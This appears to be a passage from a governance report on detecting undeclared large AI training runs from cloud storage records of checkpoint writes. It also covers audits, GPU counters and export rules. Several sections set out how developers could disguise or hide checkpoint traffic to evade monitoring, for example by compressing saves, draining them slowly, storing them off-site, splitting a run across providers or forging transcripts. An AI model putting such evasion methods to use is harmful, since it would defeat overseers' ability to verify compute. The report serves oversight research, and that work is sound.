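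Developers also need durable copies for tests in other data centres and for the model's release, even if nothing fails. GEMINI, a system by Wang and colleagues, manages the recovery copies in memory, while developers decide when to save separate copies to remote storage for debugging or further training.

### Traffic on the cluster network

*FailBench* (2026), a comparison of recovery methods, notes that copying checkpoints to a partner server allows recovery without the file system but uses memory on other servers and adds communication between them. In GEMINI's largest test, each of the 128 GPUs had 9.4 gigabytes to save, so about 1.2 terabytes crossed the network at every step. During the three hours between writes to shared storage, the servers would have sent each other about 210 terabytes of checkpoint data, none of which the storage system's counters would have recorded.

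A cloud provider that measures traffic between servers would struggle to pick out the checkpoint copies. They used only about 2.4% of each server's network capacity, averaged over a step, and GEMINI sends them with the same communication software as the training data. But servers that send the same amount to the same partners at every step might stand out. ByteRobust picks partners outside the groups that exchange data during training, which might make them easier to notice.

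REFT would leave even less traffic to detect. When it saves a checkpoint, the data moves only from the GPUs to the main memory of the same server. Data crosses the network only when a server has failed and the others have to supply the missing pieces.

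## How far the writes can be reduced or disguised

Even a run that can recover from memory usually sends some full checkpoints to shared storage. A developer can make these saves smaller, slower or rarer, or send them elsewhere. Much of this is ordinary engineering, so the writes can become harder to detect even when no one is trying to hide them.

### Smaller saves

Lossless compression, which preserves every number exactly, shrinks a full checkpoint only slightly. NVIDIA found that its compression software shrank one by a factor of only 1.14 to 1.18. The 16-bit weights shrank by a factor of almost 1.5, but Adam's two moments, which made up two-thirds of the data, shrank by a factor of 1.11 at best. An observer who didn't know about the compression would underestimate the model's size by about 15%.

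Storing only the differences from an earlier save works better for the weights. Waddington and Constantinescu (2025), in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, compared successive public checkpoints of six models bit by bit and compressed the differences to less than 60% of the original size. In a sample from BLOOM, the figure for weights fell from about 40% to under 10% as training went on, because the weights changed less. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports 38% for late checkpoints of a 6.7-billion-parameter model. But these results don't include optimizer state. The 16-bit weights take up only 2 of the usual 14 bytes per parameter in a full checkpoint, so shrinking them to a tenth would still leave 87% of the data.

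To reduce the writes much further, a developer has to store the optimizer state less precisely. *BitSnap* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the state's 32-bit numbers into groups of similar values and stores each number in 8 bits, plus a short label for its group. The paper reports that this halves the size of the optimizer state. For the weights, the software uses one bit to mark whether each weight has changed since an earlier full save, and stores only the changed ones. If no weights had changed, they would take up a sixteenth of their usual space. A small GPT-2 model came close to that limit one step after a full save. In a run that saves every few hundred steps, far more of the weights would probably have changed by the next save, and the method stops helping once about 94% of them have.

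Here is what these methods would do to a 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, assuming that the measured ratios carry over:

| Method | Size of the save | Estimate at 14 bytes per parameter | State after resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless compression of everything, at 1.18 | 11.9 TB | 0.85 trillion | exact |
| Lossless differences for the 16-bit weights, at 38% | 12.8 TB | 0.91 trillion | exact |
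| BitSnap, with weights that have all changed | 8 TB | 0.57 trillion | approximate |
| BitSnap, with weights that have barely changed | 6.1 TB | 0.44 trillion | approximate |

Approximate recovery can hurt training. When Peng and colleagues resumed training a small model from its compressed optimizer state, they put the effect on the training error at about 4.5%. They also warn that with ExCP, a method reported to shrink checkpoints by up to 70 times, the error can jump after a restart and take hundreds or thousands of steps to recover.

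### Saving one layer at a time

Selective saving leaves parts of the model out of each save. Check-N-Run, an early system of this kind, was for recommendation models. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the layers of a language model. It tracks how much each layer's weights have changed. By default, it saves most layers, with their optimizer state, once the accumulated change reaches about 0.1% of the weights' average size. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. After a crash, it restores the model from the latest copy of each layer, even though the copies come from different steps.

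This mixture seems to do little harm in fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues crashed a 7-billion-parameter run three times, and its final training error was within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's. They also argue mathematically that the harm stays bounded, but the argument assumes a much simpler error function than a language model's.

The reported savings in volume are less relevant to an observer than they look, because they come from systems designed to let developers recover from almost any step. Large runs normally save to shared storage much less often. Sun and colleagues found that LayerCheck wrote up to 22.6 times less data than LowDiff. LowDiff, described in *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (2025), saves gradients the run has already computed and uses 90.5% less storage than a simpler way of saving differences.

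Over 1,692 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, LayerCheck wrote 1,205 gigabytes, the equivalent of 11 full checkpoints. A run that saved a full checkpoint every 500 steps would have written three in that time, and one that saved every 200 steps would have written eight, so a developer who switched to LayerCheck from either schedule would send more data to storage.

The pattern of writes would look very different, though. LayerCheck made 277 writes averaging 4.35 gigabytes, about one every six steps. An observer who mistook one of these for a full checkpoint would estimate the model at about 310 million parameters. Sun and colleagues tested the method only in fine-tuning, with models of up to 7 billion parameters on a single eight-GPU server, so it is unclear how LayerCheck would behave in a large pretraining run.

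Han and colleagues point out that systems such as TierCheck, which save only changes, also need an occasional full checkpoint, because recovery takes longer as the chain of changes grows.

### Slower and less regular writes

A developer can flatten the bursts without reducing the data by writing each checkpoint to storage more slowly, as long as it finishes before the next one is due. The 800-billion-parameter run that Lockwood describes could have used storage 11 times slower. A 14-terabyte save averages 23 gigabytes per second if it takes 10 minutes, but only 0.16 if it takes a day.

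Slow drains can have innocent causes, such as cheap storage or a limit that protects other users. During Solar Open's training, the peak write rate fell by more than a quarter, and Lablup could not determine why. Each save was about 1.2 terabytes, so if the drains had taken much longer than a minute, Lablup's search for write rates above 20 gigabytes per second would have missed them all.

Some features would remain if checkpoints drained to storage more slowly. In 88% of the 406 save bursts that Lablup examined in detail, at least 50 servers were writing at the same time, and each server would still have its own shard to write. The total volume would also stay the same, as would the space taken up by any files the developer kept. An observer could therefore look at each customer's daily volume instead of searching for bursts. Daily volume would be a weaker sign of training, though, because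 many kinds of work write several terabytes a day, and far fewer write that much in regular bursts.

### What rare saving costs

A developer who wants to send much less data to storage has to save less often, and then loses more work when something fails. The Young/Daly formula's term for lost work gives the cost:

share of time lost = save interval / (2 × mean time between failures)

The table applies this to a 14-terabyte checkpoint and Solar Open's mean time between failures of 56.2 hours. One column assumes that the run has to recover from shared storage after every failure, and the other that it can recover from copies in memory after 19 failures in 20, without losing any work.

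| Save interval | Average write rate | Time lost if every failure needs storage | Time lost if one in 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23 GB/s | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| 1 hour | 3.9 GB/s | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 6 hours | 0.65 GB/s | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 0.16 GB/s | 21% | 1.1% |

These figures leave out the time spent saving and restarting. The formula is also an approximation that becomes less accurate as the interval between saves approaches the time between failures, but an exact calculation for daily saves still gives a loss of about 20%. At $4.40 per GPU-hour, the price NVIDIA uses in its examples, running Solar Open's 480 GPUs costs about $51,000 a day. Saving once a day would waste about $11,000 of that if every failure required restoring from storage, and about $540 if one in 20 did.

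The example favors the developer, because training a trillion-parameter model would normally take more GPUs than Solar Open used, so the run would fail more often. At Llama 3's rate of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, a run has about one chance in 2,300 of getting through a day without a failure, so a run that relied only on daily saves would almost never reach its next save. If only one failure in 20 required recovery from storage, a run with daily saves would lose about 19% of its running time.

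In *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing*, Mazzie (2026) expects 50 to 60 failures a day on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Even if only one in 20 required recovery from storage, that would mean two or three recoveries a day. If the run saved to storage only once a day, fewer than one attempt in ten would reach the next save. To keep lost work to 5%, the run would have to save about every 50 minutes. Writing a 14-terabyte checkpoint that often would average about 4.5 gigabytes per second.

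The one-in-20 share is an assumption and the weakest part of this calculation. If copies on two servers reduced that share to one in 1,000, the 100,000-GPU run would lose less than 3% of its time with daily saves.

The formula also accounts only for work lost to failures. A developer who saves once a day can test the model only once a day, and may have to throw away many hours of good training to undo a bad stretch.

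### Saving somewhere else

A customer can also save checkpoints where the operator of the shared storage doesn't see them, such as on the drives inside the training servers. These drives keep running totals of the data written to them. A provider that owned the drives could read the totals after the customer returned the servers, but wouldn't learn when the checkpoints were saved.

If the customer runs its own storage system on rented servers, the provider can observe the saves only through network traffic. If the customer sends them to another site, they travel over connections that providers commonly meter for billing. Sending one 14-terabyte checkpoint a day would take a steady 1.3 gigabits per second, which is easy to mistake for other business traffic. It might still look odd, because Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to exchange little data with the internet.

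A developer could also divide a run among several providers, each of which might see only some of the checkpoint writes, or none. Heim and colleagues estimate that getting around a reporting threshold this way would take more than ten providers. They also warn that providers would struggle to combine their data, partly because it is commercially sensitive.

### Who is doing the hiding

A customer that only wants cheaper or faster training will probably leave much of the signature in place. It may change the write rate and the save interval at any time, since neither matters much to it. But it needs durable full checkpoints for testing and rollback, so the size of a full save and the growth in used space are hard to remove. The signature could still disappear from the provider's records by accident, for example if the customer installs its own storage system for better performance.

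A customer who wants to hide can remove the regular timing and the high bursts just by changing software settings. It can also blur the size of its saves by writing extra data, which takes only storage and bandwidth. Reducing the total volume demands more, because the customer has to accept approximate recovery, save rarely or move the checkpoints, and moving them may leave traces on the network. Even this may be a small burden compared with hiding from a power meter. The only disguise that worked against a meter for Kimpson and colleagues required 93 to 267% more computation in small-scale training.

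No one appears to have published a test of storage-based detection against someone trying to defeat it. The drawbacks of saving less, described above, don't indicate how often a developer who did so would escape notice. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the wider problem of recognising workloads that customers deliberately obscure as an open challenge. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers attack their own detection methods to find the weaknesses.

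An operator that owns the storage can change the traffic records instead of its checkpoints, which makes every feature easy to remove. Rahman and Tajdari face the same problem with GPU measurements. Their method works against an operator only if the hardware prevents the operator from switching off the measurements, altering them or inserting false ones. Storage counters would need similar protection.

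Inspectors could also measure traffic with equipment that the operator can't secretly alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both the operator and the inspector can check, and that records a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The paper estimates that, with equipment already on the market, the design would work for clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. The device could reveal checkpoints sent to another site, provided there is no other way out of the building. It would miss checkpoints that stay on storage inside the data centre, because they would never pass through it.

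## What storage records could add to oversight

An overseer could use storage records to detect an undeclared training run, check a developer's declarations, or find saved checkpoints for an audit. The records are best suited to checking declarations, because the developer then supplies facts that an outside observer would otherwise have to guess.

### Flagging an undeclared run

A cloud provider looking for undeclared training would sensibly start with its billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these as usable today, since providers already record which chips each customer rents and for how many hours. From these records, a provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes an NVIDIA H100 performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a run of 10^26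 operations would keep 10,000 of these GPUs busy for at least 116 days. A customer that rented much less could not have reached 10^26 operations, unless it used faster 8-bit arithmetic or also rented from other providers. A provider can rule out most of its customers this way without looking at storage.

Billing doesn't show what the remaining customers did with their GPUs. Ten thousand GPUs could be training one model, training hundreds of small ones or answering users' questions. Regular bursts of writes, each several terabytes, would suggest one large model, so storage records could shorten the list of customers. But no one has measured how often this test would be wrong, and customers running some kinds of simulations and fine-tuning jobs would stay on the list. A flag would justify little more than asking the customer a question.

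Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come close to proposing this use. Their speculative list of differences between training and inference includes moments when many GPUs change activity together, such as when a run saves a checkpoint. They consider power, memory and network traffic rather than storage, and think an operator could probably disguise the pattern with a small loss of performance. They also consider governments hiding training from each other. A government that controls every customer of a data centre can split one run into jobs that look unrelated.

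### Checking a declaration

Estimates of a model's size from its saves are uncertain mainly because the observer has to assume how many bytes are saved per parameter. A customer who declares the model's size and training recipe removes that guess. If Upstage had declared that Solar Open had 102.6 billion parameters and that each took 12 bytes to save, an overseer would have expected saves of 1,231 gigabytes and would have needed an explanation for saves of 3 terabytes. The lower of the two totals that fit Lablup's figures is 1,233 gigabytes.

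A dishonest customer could declare a false training recipe that fits the traffic. A model with 1.4 trillion parameters trained with Muon produces saves of about 14 terabytes, and so does a model with one trillion parameters trained with Adam, so the customer could train the larger model and declare the smaller one. An overseer who suspected this could ask for the metadata of one checkpoint, which describes the arrays it contains, though the customer could forge that too.

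Storage records can also help check the dates a customer declares. If a customer says a run ended after 30 days, but the same servers keep writing saves of the same size for another 30, the discrepancy needs an explanation. The start date is harder to check because the customer may have begun training with another provider and then transferred the weights.

Storage records would not confirm how much computation a run used, which is what most thresholds refer to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for computation, with no independent technical check. Storage records would only test related facts, such as when each declared run was active, which save times would help establish. That might still help with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting,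 in which a data centre adds up its declared and verified work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a hidden large run. Even an honest operator's declared computation may not match the chip-hours used, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a declared run of 10^25 operations actually takes 1.5 × 10^25.

### Finding checkpoints for an audit

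Traffic can suggest that someone trained a model, but the content of checkpoints can show how they trained it. Shavit's proposal relies on content:

1. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It also records a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce.
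2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its training data in order and a series of full checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine randomly chosen chips and ask the developer for the transcript behind each hash.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one, and compare the results.

The random timing prevents the developer from swapping in other weights just before a snapshot. The comparison in the last step has to allow for small differences, because hardware doesn't repeat a long calculation exactly. If W is the saved set of weights and W′ the recomputed one, the inspectors accept the segment when

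‖W − W′‖ < ε

where ε is a small tolerance that depends on the hardware and the number of steps.

Inspectors would not have to examine many chips to catch a very large run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. At full speed, the run needs about 4% of the chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have taken one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and the chance that 60 inspections find some is:

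1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%

Shavit calculates that the same developer would face about 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3's, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

Shavit leaves open the problem of proving that a transcript is genuine. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and here a developer forging a transcript has two advantages. It knows the real transcript, and it may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original training. Another open problem is that chips also run other work, such as climate models, and the firmware has no simple way to detect when it should take snapshots.

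Later reports on verification keep the idea but solve neither problem. Scher and Thiergart think data centres could keep registries of transcripts within a year, but they rate both weight logging on chips and partial re-running as only moderately feasible, needing one to five years of development. They add that it may be impossible to rule out other transcripts that could have led to the logged weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list more than a dozen checks against forgery and say it is unclear which would be enough. One forgery they describe joins pieces of different runs and presents them as a single run. Re-running a few random segments would probably miss this, because only the joins are false.

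Baker and colleagues' list of checks includes whether the saved values date from the right times and came in the right order. Storage records could supply those times, and the developer can't easily change the records if the provider runs the storage. An auditor could also compare the number and sizes of the recorded saves with the checkpoints the developer hands over, and look for a sudden drop in used space after announcing an audit. This would require no new firmware.

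Re-running could also clear some false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check a physics simulation in the same way, by recomputing the steps between two saved states. If a laboratory's climate model looked like a training run, the laboratory could then prove that it wasn't one.

An audit only works if the files still exist, and a developer that keeps only its latest ten checkpoints would leave auditors little to examine. Keeping 500 checkpoints of 14 terabytes each takes 7 petabytes. The drives for one copy would cost about $315,000 at $90 per 2-terabyte drive, the price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation.

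Newer auditing schemes need less storage. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist commits to a hash covering all the checkpoints from one pass through the training data. A random draw then picks the segments to keep for checking, and the scientist deletes the rest. Large language models may be trained on most of their data only once, so a developer would need to commit and draw more than once per pass. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an auditing system for fine-tuning that can save fewer checkpoints and recompute the missing ones when an auditor needs them.

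### GPU counters and power draw

Researchers have tested two other signals on known workloads. Rahman and Tajdari recorded counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, such as power, temperature and memory use, once per second during 1,404 runs on up to eight GPUs. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on language models that were not in the classifier's training data. Both teams also tested deliberate disguises, and their classifiers caught most of them but did worse on the hardest ones.

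No comparable result exists for storage records, so they can't replace either signal. They do add an estimate of the model's size. A classifier that detects training on eight GPUs can't distinguish training a small model from training a small part of a very large one.

Storage records also come from different equipment than GPU records. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator's own software reads the GPU counters, so the operator could replay readings from permitted work while running something else. A tenant who did this would not change the provider's storage counters. Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe avoids the operator's software, but someone has to install it on the hardware and probably guard it continuously, whereas storage counters already cover whole clusters. Storage records help less when the operator controls both the GPUs and the storage, though the operator would then have to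 make two sets of false records agree.

A rough calculation shows how adding GPU counters to storage records could narrow the list of suspected pretraining runs. In the earlier invented example, a storage rule flags 123 jobs: nine large pretraining runs, 40 fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning jobs, and 74 simulations, backups and other jobs. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates held for these jobs, their classifier would clear about 72 of the last group and almost none of the others. About 51 jobs would remain, and slightly more than one in six would be a large pretraining run, compared with one in 14 before. GPU counters can rule out work that isn't training, but they can't rule out fine-tuning, because it is also training.

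### The case against using storage records

A developer may treat the size of its model as a trade secret, and an estimate from storage records could reveal it. The provider or vendor already holds the records, so the added risk comes from analysing them and sharing the result. A provider could reduce that risk by reporting only that a customer's saves exceed an agreed size. This wouldn't help a customer whose provider also develops AI models and would want to know the size itself. Such a customer would presumably want an independent body to do the analysis.

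Contracts and privacy rules may also limit how providers can use storage records for oversight. Heim and colleagues note that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restrict how providers handle customers' data. A count of bytes from a company's cluster reveals little about any person, but some vendors' reports include user names, which reveal more. Commercial confidentiality is probably the bigger obstacle, since a contract might allow a provider to use its measurements to run the service but not to investigate customers. A law could create an exception, and Heim and colleagues give the example of laws that require providers to report child sexual abuse material. A law covering storage records would have to specify which records providers may examine and for what purpose.

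The provider's counters don't record storage traffic for customers who run their own storage. The provider would still know from its bills that a customer was renting thousands of GPUs without matching storage, and it could ask for the customer's records, but the customer would then be supplying the evidence about itself. The provider also couldn't treat missing storage traffic as suspicious, because many customers have ordinary technical reasons for running their own storage.

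A false report may force a customer to reveal confidential work or lose access to its GPUs during an investigation, and the provider may lose the customer. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to want fewer false alarms than a regulator would accept, even if that means missing some training. Without measured error rates, neither providers nor regulators could sensibly choose how sensitive to make a storage rule. Storage records are best kept out of the final decision, but they could serve as one of the cheap, less reliable checks that Shavit suggests looking for to prompt more expensive ones. A provider would ask the customer about a flagged job, compare the answer with billing records and GPU counters, and make a report only if they didn't match.

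### What providers have to report now

The rescinded Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. As of December 2026, the main new American requirements come from an export-control rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 19 November 2026, with immediate effect. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

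The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, if the total is a simple sum. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted companies, and that the centres should check this themselves. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a centre withholds the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target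 Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need about their customers' customers and how they use the computing power.

These summaries don't mention storage records, but the rule is long and may contain details they leave out. The rule could also change, since BIS is accepting comments until 18 January 2027. Congress has considered a related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand BIS's authority over rented computing power. In the European Union, the AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations apply to the models' developers.

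The American rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies. A provider might see from storage records that a customer was probably training a large model, but not for whom.
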